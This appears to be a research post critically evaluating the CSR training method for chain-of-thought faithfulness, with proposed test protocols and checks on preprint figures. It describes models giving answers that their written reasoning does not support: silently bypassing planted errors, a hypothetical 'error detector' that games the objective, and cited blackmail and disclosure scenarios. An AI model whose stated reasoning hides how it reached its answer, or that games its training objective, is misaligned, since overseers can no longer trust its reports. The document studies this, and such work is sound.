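Two other measures delete text instead of changing it, so they need neither operators nor a verifier. For any set of tokens R in the trace,

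comprehensiveness = KL( P(Y | T, X) ‖ P(Y | T without R, X) )

sufficiency = KL( P(Y | T, X) ‖ P(Y | R, X) )

Comprehensiveness is high when deleting R changes the answer, and sufficiency is *low* when R alone is enough to preserve it. Suppose R is the last step of the crayon trace, "20 − 8 = 12". A model that depends on its trace could still get 12 without this step by taking the 8 from the previous step and subtracting it from 20, so comprehensiveness could be near zero. Editing R would test whether the model responds to the step's content.

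Deletion is useful when a trace has no clear steps to edit. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* covers 14 models, many of which often wrote traces that people could barely read. Accuracy fell sharply when a model received only the legible parts of its trace, so those parts weren't enough to preserve its performance. An editor could hardly have tested the illegible parts by planting a logical error in them.

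Akter and colleagues present a theorem that the KL shift after an edit "dominates" comprehensiveness and sufficiency, meaning that on average it is at least as large. But a larger number isn't necessarily a better measure, and a large value for sufficiency is a sign that R was not enough. The theorem also claims to cover every choice of R, including the whole trace. A counterexample would be a model that can't solve a problem without a trace but repairs any single error in one. Deleting the whole trace would shift its answer a lot, while an edit would hardly shift it.

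### A test that differs from the training

COS counts changed answers, while CSR's loss rewards the KL shift, but both use the same kind of edit. A high COS therefore shows that the training achieved its immediate goal. A test of whether the model has learned to depend on its reasoning more generally has to differ from the training in several ways.

The test should use unfamiliar types of error. Akter and colleagues tried this, for instance by training on arithmetic signs and testing on comparison signs, and COS stayed between 64% and 77%, but the edits still only replaced single words or symbols. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more varied set of flawed maths traces, made for training a reward model. Some contain a wrong operation or an arithmetic slip, much like CSR's edits. Others drop a case, confuse units, jump to an unsupported conclusion, stop too early, or add filler. An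 automatic judge gave wrong operations the lowest average score of the seven types (0.23) and premature answers the highest (0.37), so a swapped sign may be one of the easier errors to notice.

Planted errors, even of unfamiliar types, may be easier to detect than real ones. *World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) trained a vision-language model to prefer valid physics traces to copies with one planted error. The model preferred the valid trace 84% of the time for error types it had trained on, 79% for new types, and 71% when the invalid traces were its own mistakes.

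The test also needs its own editor. CSR's learned editor favours edits to the last step and edits that the model already responds to, so reusing it would overstate how much the model's answers depend on the trace. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) gives a suitable prompt for a language model. It tells the editing model to introduce a single error that would lead to a wrong answer if followed, and not to solve the problem. Requiring an error of this kind rules out breaking a redundant check at the end of the trace, which CSR's gate can let through.

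*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes two edits to GSM8K traces that can serve as controls, since a model has good reason to keep its answer after either one. Both are more demanding than a paraphrase. The first converts units partway through, such as dollars to cents, while keeping the final result valid. The second leaves the correct equation in place and adds a claim that the problem's author believes a different, incorrect one.

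Finally, the error has to carry through to the end of the trace, so that no later step still supports the old answer. A program can recompute the later steps, or it can delete them and have the model continue. The second method works better for prose, but the model may fix the error as it continues.

### When the model repairs the error

The text a model writes after a broken step can help distinguish error repair from a shortcut. A repair is *open* if the model points out the mistake and *silent* if it reaches the right answer without doing so.

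Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied both kinds. They changed one number in a valid trace for an arithmetic problem and had the model continue from there. They checked by hand that following the error would lead to a wrong answer, then read the responses and sorted them. (They call open repair "faithful" and silent repair "unfaithful".)

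GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when a number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more open repairs and fewer silent ones. In the other two models, most of the increase was in silent repairs.

Yee and colleagues also varied the position of the error, but only with GPT-4. The model recovered most often when the wrong number contradicted one stated earlier, less often when the error was in a new calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. Open repairs followed this pattern closely, while silent repairs varied much less with the error's position. This suggests that two different processes are involved, and the one behind silent repair seems to depend less on the trace. The pattern is also a reason to carry errors through the rest of the trace. CSR's edit to "20 + 8 = 12" leaves the correct result in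 place, which should make the error easier to repair.

A model that silently repairs an error may still be using the trace. If it reads "20 − 8 = 15" and answers 12, it may have redone the subtraction using numbers from the trace. An open repair may also have no effect on the answer, if the model already had its answer before it announced the correction.

In 2026, Anand inserted arithmetic errors into models' partial reasoning on GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, caught the error and recovered in up to 90.2% of cases. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the traces of such models, often left the error uncorrected but still gave the right answer. The rate of this unfaithful reasoning rose with model size, reaching 47.8% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 44.8% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

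COS doesn't distinguish between these behaviours, and it heavily penalises the better one. A model that recovers from 90.2% of errors has a COS of at most 9.8%, less than half of what Akter and colleagues report for ordinary fine-tuning.

Anand concludes that imitation doesn't teach a model to verify its steps. That is plausible, but the two groups also differ in size and in the models they started from. The comparison is also less direct for o3-mini, because OpenAI doesn't give outside users access to the model's raw reasoning.

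He also looked at the larger distilled models' internal activity before they began to reason. The right answer was among their ten most likely tokens 94.1% of the time, yet accuracy fell to 33.9% when he removed the trace. He thinks these models use the trace as extra computing time and don't check what it contains. If so, they would appear to depend heavily on the trace when it is deleted, but often not when it is edited. The 94.1% is less impressive than it looks, because many answers are small whole numbers, which are easy to include in ten guesses.

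### Whether a model should follow a broken step

Long reasoning usually contains errors, so a model that can't recover from them will do badly on hard problems. Training a model to follow every error could easily make it less useful.

But sometimes the model should follow the change. Suppose a person corrects a price that the model looked up and included in its trace. The question doesn't contain the price, so the model has no grounds for going back to the old one. If it keeps its original answer, it is ignoring the correction. A high COS is desirable for edits like this, but not for a changed sign that contradicts the question.

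For agents that use tools, it is sometimes more useful to measure whether the evidence supports the final answer. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* proposes checking whether this still holds after editing the reasoning and keeping the evidence fixed. An agent would then not be penalized for keeping a well-supported answer after a bad reasoning step.

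Open repair mostly resolves the conflict, because the user gets the right answer and the full trace, including the correction, supports it. CSR training doesn't allow open repair, because it computes the answer distribution immediately after the edited trace. The model can follow the error or silently reject it, but it can't write "that should be a minus sign". If the model could write another sentence or two before answering, the loss could treat open and silent repair differently, though someone would have to design a reward that does so.

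### How models respond without this training

Bourigault found that closed commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two older GPT-4o models, changed their answers after 84.1% of edits. The program edited a reference trace supplied with the test, not the model's own. It changed one physical variable, for example by reversing a force, and then prompted the model to say whether its answer changed given the new state. Most capable models will take new information into account when it is pointed out to them. The result therefore doesn't tell us how much they rely on steps they wrote themselves, and it is weak evidence that current models hardly need CSR. It also comes with no figure for harmless edits.

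Akter and colleagues report much lower sensitivity in older models. Without CSR training, GPT-4 and Claude had a COS of 29% to 37% on legal, scientific and financial questions. Adding CSR's principles to the prompt raised this by 16 to 18 points, so wording alone can make a large difference. Their results on open-ended tasks are harder to accept. They report a COS of 26.8% for Claude 3 on WritingPrompts, a collection of short-story prompts, but COS counts only correctly answered questions, and a story prompt has no correct answer.

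Newer models tested on GSM8K don't show a typical level of dependence on the trace either. Basu and Chakraborty got very different results for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6. The type of edit, the task and the prompt all affect the result, so a single percentage for "current models" would mean little.

### Text the model didn't write

Most of these tests insert text that the model would probably never have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether that matters. They used scenarios in which a model may blackmail someone or expose private information, and tried to change the model's decision by adding a sentence to its reasoning, such as one expressing doubt or an ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model write many possible next sentences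 and picked one with the intended meaning.

The inserted handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision. The self-written ones had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or disclosure completely. The difference was smaller in the text right around the new sentence. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of self-written ones, and ignored 24.5% and 11.4% respectively. Models apparently often responded to a handwritten sentence at first and then returned to their original course.

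Self-written sentences also fit their context better, so authorship may not be the only cause. Still, a model's resistance to an inserted error may greatly understate how much it depends on its own reasoning. In a related result from Bourigault, giving Claude Opus 4.7 an accurate description of the initial physical state lowered its accuracy by 9 points compared with letting it write its own.

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues contrasts more sharply with Anand's results. They gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and had the model finish each one 100 times. The model usually gave the hinted answer more often when they copied more of the trace.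 It was readily misled by reasoning it had written itself, although a distilled model of the same family and size often bypassed the errors Anand planted. The tasks were different, but part of that apparent bypassing may be a reaction to text that looks out of place.

Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write the idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept generating new continuations until they had some in which the idea never returned. When they measured only the immediate effect of replacing a sentence, every kind of sentence in the blackmail reasoning seemed about equally important. When they kept the idea out, sentences that formed a plan seemed more important than the others.

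CSR's edits are foreign text too, since few models would write "20 + 8 = 12". Training on them might teach a model to rely on its reasoning, or merely to give odd insertions more weight. A test with errors the model made itself would help distinguish these possibilities.

### A protocol for sorting responses

A better test would record how the answer changed and what the model wrote on the way. It could run as follows:

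1. The model answers each question several times. The tester keeps both right and wrong answers, notes which traces are valid, and measures how often the answer varies without any edit.
2. For the valid traces with correct answers, a separate editor plants one error of a type that training didn't include. It chooses the position at random and records the answer that the error should lead to. If this matches the original answer, the tester discards the edit.
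3. The tester cuts the trace after the error and has the model continue. In a second version, a program carries the error through to the end and the model answers immediately.
4. The tester repeats the procedure with harmless edits and, where possible, with errors taken from the model's other attempts at the same question.
5. Readers sort each continued response into one of four groups.

| Response | Final answer | Text after the error | If the trace breaks at "20 + 8 =" |
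|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the edit | The one the error leads to | Accepts the error | 28 |
| Repairs openly | The original | Identifies the error | 12, after noting that Jessie spent money |
| Repairs silently | The original | Doesn't mention the error | 12, with no explanation |
| Fails | Any other | Anything | 7 |

The silent group still includes cases where the model took a shortcut. Having the model answer with no trace would help separate these cases from the rest. If it still gets the question right, it probably took a shortcut. Otherwise, it probably used the intact part of the broken trace.

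COS leaves out questions that the model originally got wrong. For these, the editor can fix the faulty step instead of corrupting a correct one. A model that depends on its trace should then switch to the right answer.

People should do at least some of the sorting. Yee and colleagues couldn't build an accurate automatic classifier for repairs, and Jia and Mu's automatic estimate of bypassing depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

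Here are invented results for two models that each answered 800 questions correctly.

| | Follows | Repairs openly | Repairs silently | Fails | COS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 560 | 70 | 50 | 120 | 85% |
| Model B | 470 | 300 | 20 | 10 | 60% |

Model A scores 25 points higher than Model B on COS. But 120 of Model A's changed answers were not the ones the error led to, and its written reasoning accounts for the answer in only 630 cases, compared with 770 for Model B.

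## Judging the reported gains in faithfulness and the cost in accuracy

Akter and colleagues report that CSR raises COS by about 60 points on arithmetic, logic and multi-document questions and lowers accuracy by less than one point. But they have posted three versions of the preprint, and the method changed much more between the first two than some of the results did.

### Three versions of the preprint

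Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), the same three authors in a different order, posted version 1 on 1 September as *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*. That version of CSR swaps one randomly chosen operator per trace and has no learned editor or verifier. They tested it on GSM8K, PrOntoQA (logical deduction about fictional entities) and Blocks World (planning how to move blocks).

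Version 2, *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, followed on 25 September. It introduced the editor, the verifier and the gate, and replaced PrOntoQA and Blocks World with HotpotQA, ProofWriter, PubMedQA and MBPP. Version 3, *Causal Consistency Regularization*, is dated 5 January 2026. Akter and colleagues repeat the main claims in its abstract.

In version 2, the researchers promise to release their code "upon acceptance". The preprint's page lists no journal, conference or link to code, and no peer-reviewed version or independent replication seems to have appeared.

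### The main results

For version 2, Akter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Each cell gives COS, then accuracy, in per cent.

| Training (version 2) | GSM8K | HotpotQA | ProofWriter | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.4 / 81.3 | 25.1 / 78.1 | 19.8 / 76.8 | 28.7 / 70.8 |
| Process reward model | 52.3 / 81.7 | 49.8 / 78.4 | 47.9 / 77.1 | 41.4 / 71.8 |
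| CSR | 85.1 / 80.5 | 84.6 / 77.2 | 82.3 / 76.1 | 67.3 / 70.1 |

On MBPP, the Python tasks, COS rose from 18.5 with ordinary fine-tuning to 79.2 with CSR.

A process reward model is a second model that scores individual reasoning steps. Akter and colleagues trained theirs on correctness labels from the verifiers, used its scores to train Llama-2, and gave each method the same compute budget. This method beat ordinary fine-tuning on both accuracy and COS on all four datasets, so it is the better baseline for judging CSR. CSR scored 26 to 35 points higher than it on COS but 1.0 to 1.7 points lower on accuracy, a larger loss of accuracy than in the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning.

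The process reward model also achieved between a third and a half of CSR's gain in COS without training on any broken traces. Learning to write better steps evidently made the answers depend more on those steps, although the training didn't require this.

The baselines omit PINTO, SCOTT and FRODO, which would be more informative comparisons because they, like CSR, train on damaged or counterfactual traces. Without them, we can't tell from the table whether CSR's loss works better than theirs or whether any training on broken traces would work as well.

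Version 1 has a similar pattern for the smaller Llama-2-7B. Its process supervision trained the model on correct traces that people had annotated.

| Training (version 1) | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | Blocks World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3 / 75.4 | 24.8 / 81.2 | 18.1 / 68.5 |
| Process supervision | 55.7 / 76.1 | 61.2 / 82.5 | 49.5 / 70.1 |
| CSR | 88.6 / 74.8 | 91.4 / 80.1 | 82.3 / 66.9 |

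Shihab and colleagues also paraphrased the traces to see whether the model kept its answer. On GSM8K, the ordinary model changed its answer after 21.8% of paraphrases and 21.3% of operator swaps, so its low COS may reflect only unsteady answers. The CSR model changed its answer after 7.5% of paraphrases and 88.6% of swaps, which is the desired pattern. Its steadiness under paraphrase is a little surprising, because the loss has no term for it. The KL term may be making the model more confident on the original trace, so that a paraphrase is less likely to change its answer.

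### Is the accuracy loss real?

On GSM8K, accuracy is 0.8 points lower with CSR, and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.6. If ordinary fine-tuning varies as much, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.6. On HotpotQA, accuracy is 0.9 points lower and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the same assumption gives an interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.9. Three seeds are too few to establish that CSR lowers accuracy on either benchmark, or to rule out losses more than twice as large as those reported.

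However, accuracy fell on all four datasets in the version 2 table and all three in version 1. It also fell in two pilot studies, from 85.3% to 84.5% on HellaSwag and from 42.1% to 41.7% on questions that required retrieved documents. The training therefore probably does reduce accuracy slightly.

Other ways of training models to depend on their reasoning may avoid the loss of accuracy. Yu and colleagues added a reward for causally important reasoning to the reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5 models, and the models were as accurate as those trained on answers alone.

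### Results beyond the training data

Version 2 contains two tests of whether the model learned something general. One keeps the dataset and changes the type of edit, and the other changes the dataset.

| CSR training | Test | COS, ordinary | COS, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, arithmetic signs | GSM8K, comparison signs | 12.3 | 71.4 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic signs | GSM8K, "all" and "some" | 8.7 | 64.2 |
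| HotpotQA, entities | HotpotQA, "before" and "after" | 15.6 | 76.8 |
| HotpotQA, entities | HotpotQA, causal connectives | 18.2 | 73.5 |
| GSM8K | AQuA | 34.2 | 51.7 |
| GSM8K | SVAMP | 28.1 | 49.3 |
| HotpotQA | Natural Questions | 23.8 | 41.2 |
| ProofWriter | LogicNLI | 19.4 | 38.7 |

Akter and colleagues take the new edit types as strong evidence that CSR teaches general principles. The result for "all" and "some" is a reason to doubt this. Suppose a crayon trace reads "all 4 packs cost 2 dollars each, so she spent 4 × 2 = 8 dollars". Changing "all" to "some" doesn't change any of the calculations, and a sensible reader would still answer 12. If many of the edits were like this, a COS of 64.2 means the model often changed its answer when it shouldn't have.

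Changing the dataset reduced the effect much more. SVAMP's short arithmetic word problems need the same four operations as GSM8K's, yet the trained model's COS was 49.3 on SVAMP and 85.1 on GSM8K. SVAMP's problems are easier, which could account for part of the difference. But unfamiliar edits on GSM8K scored higher than familiar ones on SVAMP, so the model seems to have learned something tied to the traces in its training set.

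On new datasets, dependence on traces rose by 17 to 21 points, which is also about what a developer could get by changing the prompt. When Akter and colleagues put CSR's principles into the prompt for Llama-2-13B without fine-tuning it, COS on maths rose by 17.1 points.

#### Other model families

Akter and colleagues also applied CSR to Mistral and Llama-3 models and to one with 70 billion parameters, and describe the gains as consistent. In the abstract of version 3, they write that CSR transfers across model families with "94.2 to 96.7 percent success". In version 2, the same range describes how well the mathematical and logical operators carried over to other models, which is a much weaker claim. Operators such as the plus sign look the same in any model's trace, so an editor could find them in 95% of cases even if editing them didn't change the answers.

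#### Voting over several traces

Self-consistency improves a trained model's answers by having it write several traces for the same question and taking the most common answer. In version 2, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and from 80.5% to 85.7% after CSR. In version 1, with five traces per question and the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and from 74.8% to 80.2% after CSR.

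CSR's final advantage is only 1.6 points in one case and 1.3 in the other, with no spread reported for either. The advantage is still among the more interesting findings because the loss doesn't reward it. Shihab and colleagues suggest that CSR produces better individual traces, but this explanation is hard to accept because the model's accuracy with a single trace is slightly lower.

Dependence on the trace would explain it better. A model that takes a shortcut will tend to give the same wrong answer all five times, and voting can't fix that. If the answer follows the trace, errors in different traces lead to different wrong answers, and the right answer can win with two votes out of five. But anything else that made wrong answers more varied would have the same effect.

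#### Questions that need retrieved documents

The weakest result comes from a pilot on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, in which the model answered from retrieved documents. COS rose from 18.3 to only 34.9, so about two-thirds of the initially correct answers remained correct when the trace was broken. The model's citation score also improved, from 0.31 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging because CSR doesn't score citations.

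Oddly, the model trained on HotpotQA scored 41.2 on the same question set in the transfer test. One would expect the study aimed at Natural Questions to do at least as well, although the two tests may have supplied evidence in different ways.

### One result from two methods

The most serious problem appears when the two September versions are side by side. Both contain a GSM8K result for Llama-2-13B.

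| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit used in training | One random operator swap | Learned editor, up to several edits |
| Verifier and gate | No | Yes |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001, with LoRA |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, COS / accuracy | 15.7 / 81.3 | 22.4 / 81.3 |
| CSR, COS / accuracy | 85.1 / 80.5 | 85.1 / 80.5 |

The training has changed in almost every respect since version 1, but COS and accuracy after CSR are the same to a tenth of a point. Given the reported spread between seeds, two separate sets of runs would agree this closely only about one time in 500, even if the methods were equally good. The figures were most likely carried over from version 1.

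This also explains why Akter and colleagues have two COS figures for random swaps, 85.1 from version 1 and 61.2 from version 2. The smaller model in version 1 reached 88.6 with random swaps, higher than any version 2 result for the editor.

The baseline COS, measured after ordinary fine-tuning, changed from 15.7 in version 1 to 22.4 in version 2, while accuracy stayed at 81.3%. Because 15.7 was lower than the smaller model's 21.3, Shihab and colleagues had concluded that larger models reason less faithfully, so developers can't expect scale to solve the problem. The new figure is higher than 21.3 and no longer supports that conclusion.

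The abstract of version 3 still seems to use the old baseline. It claims gains of "up to 70 percentage points" over ordinary fine-tuning and process supervision, but the largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning in the version 2 table is 62.7 points. A gain of nearly 70 requires the version 1 baseline of 15.7 (85.1 − 15.7 = 69.4). The largest gain over process supervision in version 1 is 32.9 points.

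### Figures that don't add up

In version 2, Akter and colleagues divide the test examples into four groups by what the edit changed. The groups cover all the examples, so their average COS, weighted by group size, should equal the overall COS.

| Group | GSM8K: share | GSM8K: COS | HotpotQA: share | HotpotQA: COS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit hits a step that matters | 78.3% | 89.2 | 71.2% | 92.1 |
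| Edit hits one that doesn't | 15.2% | 47.3 | 18.9% | 51.7 |
| Trace has another route to the answer | 4.7% | 52.1 | 7.3% | 48.3 |
| Trace is already broken | 1.8% | 31.2 | 2.6% | 29.8 |
| Weighted average | | 80.0 | | 79.6 |
| Reported overall COS | | 85.1 | | 84.6 |

Both averages are about 5 points too low. COS counts only correctly answered questions, while the shares refer to all questions, but that can't plausibly explain the shortfall. For GSM8K to reach 85.1, the model would need about 93% accuracy when the edit hits a step that matters and 36% in the other groups combined. A difference that large isn't believable, because which step an editor targets has little to do with whether the model had already answered correctly.

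The same analysis lists COS scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency as though these two measures were competing training methods, and it isn't clear which model the scores are for.

The HotpotQA baseline has another problem. Akter and colleagues report a "flip recall" of 55.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 92.1% for CSR. Recall here would normally mean the share of meaningful edits after which the answer changes, and the CSR figure matches the 92.1 in the table above. If 71.2% of edits were meaningful for the ordinary model too, its overall COS must have been at least 0.712 × 55.7 = 39.7, but the main table gives 25.1. With the higher baseline, CSR's gain on HotpotQA would be at most 45 points, not 59.5.

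The CSR model supposedly reaches 89.3% accuracy when it skips the 10% of questions on which it is least confident, against 82.1% for the standard model. But it gets only 77.2% of all HotpotQA questions right, so even if every skipped answer would have been wrong, its accuracy on the remaining 90% could be at most 77.2 / 90 = 85.8%. On GSM8K the maximum is 89.4%, so 89.3% is barely possible, and only if practically every skipped answer would have been wrong. The figure would make sense for a model more accurate than any in the main table.

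Akter and colleagues report the same four figures for two different measurements, which is harder to excuse. In a synthetic test where they knew which operators affected the answer, their method identified those operators 94.2%, 87.6%, 78.3% and 65.1% of the time on four kinds of problem, from simple chains to complex dependencies. A separate table gives the same numbers, in the same order, as the share of operators that matter in simple arithmetic, multi-step maths, logical reasoning and clinical text. Two different measurements on different data would not match like this, so at least one set can't be what its label describes.

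The fine-tuning and prompting results are also close, though not identical, for open-ended text. Fine-tuning Llama-2 with CSR raised COS from 28.4 to 41.7 on a dialogue dataset and from 24.1 to 36.8 on short stories. Prompting GPT-4 with CSR's principles raised it from 28.7 to 42.1 and from 24.3 to 37.9 on the same two datasets. Two such different setups could produce scores this similar by chance, but it is unlikely.

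Some of the reported figures are consistent with each other. In version 1, COS on GSM8K was 85.7 for swaps between plus and minus and 91.2 for swaps between multiplication and division. Weighting the two equally gives 88.5, close to the reported 88.6, and the same calculation for ordinary fine-tuning gives exactly the reported 21.3.

### Statistics and loose ends

In the main table of version 2, every interval labelled "95% CI" (confidence interval) is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, although Akter and colleagues say they computed the intervals by bootstrap, recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data. With three seeds, a standard 95% interval for the mean is about 2.5 times as wide, which changes the ±0.6 for CSR's accuracy on GSM8K to ±1.5.

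They also report an effect size of 2.47, using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by their typical spread. The GSM8K gain of 62.7 points, divided by a spread of about 2.3, gives 27 instead. Even the smallest COS gain in the main table, 25.9 points over the process reward model on PubMedQA, gives about 9. Treating each question as a separate observation makes the GSM8K effect about 1.6, which doesn't match the reported figure either.

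The remaining slips are smaller:

- In the text, Akter and colleagues claim that calibration (how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy) improved by 2.6 to 3.1 points. Their table shows an improvement of 0.7.
- In an analysis of 600 failures, the shares of the four causes add up to 116.5%. Some failures may have had two causes, but they don't say so.
- In a larger analysis of 2,847 failures, the shares do add up to 100%. They then tested remedies on 712 incoherent traces, when 24.7% of 2,847 is only 703. Three other categories have the same small excess.
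- The dataset statistics in version 2 describe PrOntoQA and Blocks World, for which that version gives no results. The paragraph is left over from version 1.
- The bibliography of version 1 credits PINTO to three people who didn't write it and gives it the wrong subtitle.

None of these mistakes would matter much alone, since a wrong reference doesn't change a measurement and leftover paragraphs are common in hurried revisions. But together they make copying errors a more likely explanation for the larger problems, and they are a reason not to give the benefit of the doubt to figures that nobody can recompute.

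### If the figures hold

Based on the version 2 results, out of every 1,000 GSM8K questions, the model would answer 813 correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, and 182 of those answers would change when the trace breaks. After CSR, which needs no human labels for the steps, it would answer 805 correctly, and 685 of those would change. That is 8 fewer correct answers, but about 500 more that respond to the trace. If those responses were sensible, most developers who want readable reasoning would accept the lower accuracy.

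The benefit would be much narrower outside arithmetic, logic and code. Akter and colleagues estimate that structured domains account for 40 to 60% of high-stakes reasoning deployments, but they give no basis for the figure in their abstract. Answering medical or legal questions from documents looks more like the tasks in PubMedQA or the retrieval pilot, where the results were weaker.

A large rise in COS on the trained type of edit is quite plausible despite the faults, because the loss rewards nearly the same thing that COS counts. The size of the rise is much less certain, since the baseline differs between versions and the headline figure doesn't match the subgroup figures. The evidence fits a gain of 40 points about as well as one of 60.

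As long as the same result is reported for both methods, the claim that the learned editor contributes has almost no support. The claim of a small loss in accuracy has moderate support. The difference has the expected sign in every comparison, but the claim depends on a baseline that looks high. That baseline is Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, fine-tuned for three epochs on 7,473 problems with low-rank weight updates and a loss computed only on the answer. Its 81.3% on GSM8K would be a notable result even without CSR.

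That baseline is also the easiest result to check, because the model's weights and the dataset are public and the run needs no editor, verifier or unreleased code. If ordinary fine-tuning came out far below 81.3%, we could infer little about CSR's effect on a real model from the reported 0.8-point drop in accuracy. If it came out close to 81.3%, the next run to try would be CSR with random swaps, for which the two versions predict a COS of 85.1 and 61.2.

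## Checking whether the objective was met without faithful reasoning

A model can have a low CSR loss and a COS of 100% while getting every correct answer directly from the question, as long as it can also tell when a trace contains an error.

### A model that only checks for errors

On the crayon problem, such a model would work like this:

1. It works out 12 from the question, without using the trace.
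2. It checks the trace for a false equation.
3. If it finds none, it answers 12. If it finds one, it gives some other number, say 7.

Here it is beside a model that follows its trace, with equal confidence and λ = 0.5.

| | Follows the trace | Only checks for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 12 with the valid trace | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Task loss | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Answer after "20 + 8 = 12" | 28 | 7 |
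| KL divergence | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Total loss | −1.86 | −1.86 |
| COS | 100% | 100% |
| Answers kept after a paraphrase | 100% | 100% |

A model that follows its trace and one that doesn't would have the same loss at any λ, so no choice of λ favours the one that does. The gate doesn't favour it either, because a model that learns to predict the verifier's judgement can earn the reward every time.

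The error detector uses the trace only to check whether any equation is false, and a false equation changes its answer. Someone reading the steps to find out where the 12 came from would be misled.

Good results on harmless edits don't rule this out. On HotpotQA, Akter and colleagues report that the CSR model kept its answer after 94.3% of paraphrases and 91.8% of inserted distractors, compared with 78.2% and 71.4% for the ordinary model. An error detector could do just as well. (The distractor figure is odd anyway, because CSR's editor also inserts distractors to break HotpotQA traces.)

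A model is unlikely to act as a pure error detector on hard problems, because it would have to solve them without a trace, and Kimi-K2.5 could do that for only 2% of Basu and Chakraborty's maths problems. Pure error detection is more feasible on the easy questions where CSR mostly applies. The published example is mild evidence against it, because the trained model answered 28 rather than an arbitrary number. However, a model that answers from the question unless it finds a false equation, and then recomputes that equation, would also answer 28.

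### Carrying the error through

A consistent edit reveals both kinds of error detector. The tester changes the last step to "20 + 8 = 28" and the conclusion to say that Jessie has 28 dollars left. Every equation is now true, so an error detector finds no error and answers 12.

| Model | 20 + 8 = 12 | 20 + 8 = 28 | 20 + 8 = (text ends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the steps | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Answers from the question, gives 7 if an equation is false | 7 | 12 | 12 |
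| Answers from the question, recomputes a false equation | 28 | 12 | 12 |
| Copies the last result, gives 7 if an equation is false | 7 | 28 | nothing to copy |
| Repairs errors | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The edit in the first column is the kind used in CSR training, and the first four models are equally sensitive to it as measured by COS. The consistent edit detects the two models that answer from the question, but the truncated edit is needed to detect the copier.

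The tester should count how often the answer becomes 28, the result that follows from the edited trace, rather than how often it changes. A more sophisticated detector could compare the trace's conclusion with its own answer and switch to 7 whenever they differ, so it would also change its answer here. Using several edits with different targets makes a match by chance unlikely. For example, changing 4 × 2 = 8 to 4 + 2 = 6 leads to 20 − 6 = 14. Yes/no questions work poorly for this test because there is only one other answer to switch to.

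A model that still answers 12 despite the planted error may have repaired it. This is easier to tell if the model can write before it answers. *RFEval*, which also plants flawed reasoning, counts a response as faithful if it follows the flaw to a wrong answer or openly corrects it, and as unfaithful if it silently corrects the answer, as an error detector would.

For arithmetic, the gate discards consistent edits, so CSR never trains on them. HotpotQA may be different, because Akter and colleagues describe an editor that swaps the entity linking two documents and then updates a later sentence to match. If the verifier rejects the edited trace, the training includes something close to this test. But they don't report how often the model's new answer followed from the edit.

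### The theorem about deletion

Akter and colleagues offer two theorems in support of CSR. Under the *dominance theorem*, editing a trace shifts the answer at least as much, on average, as deleting any part of it or keeping only that part. The theorem assumes that the edit changes direct causes of the answer and makes R* inconsistent, where R* is the smallest part of the trace that is enough to preserve the answer.

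The proof appeals to the data-processing inequality, a standard result that putting two distributions through the same process can't make them easier to tell apart. That doesn't rank an edit against a deletion, because they are different changes to the input. The proof then states that

KL after editing R* ≥ KL after deleting R*

as though this followed. But this is one case of the theorem itself, so the proof assumes what it needs to show.

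The inequality doesn't always hold. It can fail if a model's only candidate answers are 12 and 28 and it partly copies the old result when the last step reads "20 + 8 = 12".

| Last step | Probabilities (12, 28) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| Edited | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.037 |
| Deleted | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.368 |

Deletion moves the answer distribution ten times as far as the edit.

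The proof ends with the claim that no part R of the trace has a higher sufficiency score than R*, where the score measures how much the answer shifts when only R remains. But R* is enough to preserve the answer, so its score is zero. If the claim held, every other part would also score zero, including an empty one, so the model would give the same answers with no trace.

Edits can still cause larger shifts in practice. When Akter and colleagues identified the operators perfectly, edits scored 0.847, compared with 0.523 for sufficiency and 0.501 for comprehensiveness. When half the operators were wrong, edits scored lowest, at 0.478, compared with 0.534 for sufficiency and 0.509 for comprehensiveness. The first result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't fix its proof.

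### The theorem about shortcuts

The second theorem concerns a model that can use either the trace T or a shortcut feature S, such as a keyword in the question. According to the theorem, the trained model's answer will respond far more to T than to S if the edits don't affect S, more than half of the training examples receive the KL term, and λ is large enough.

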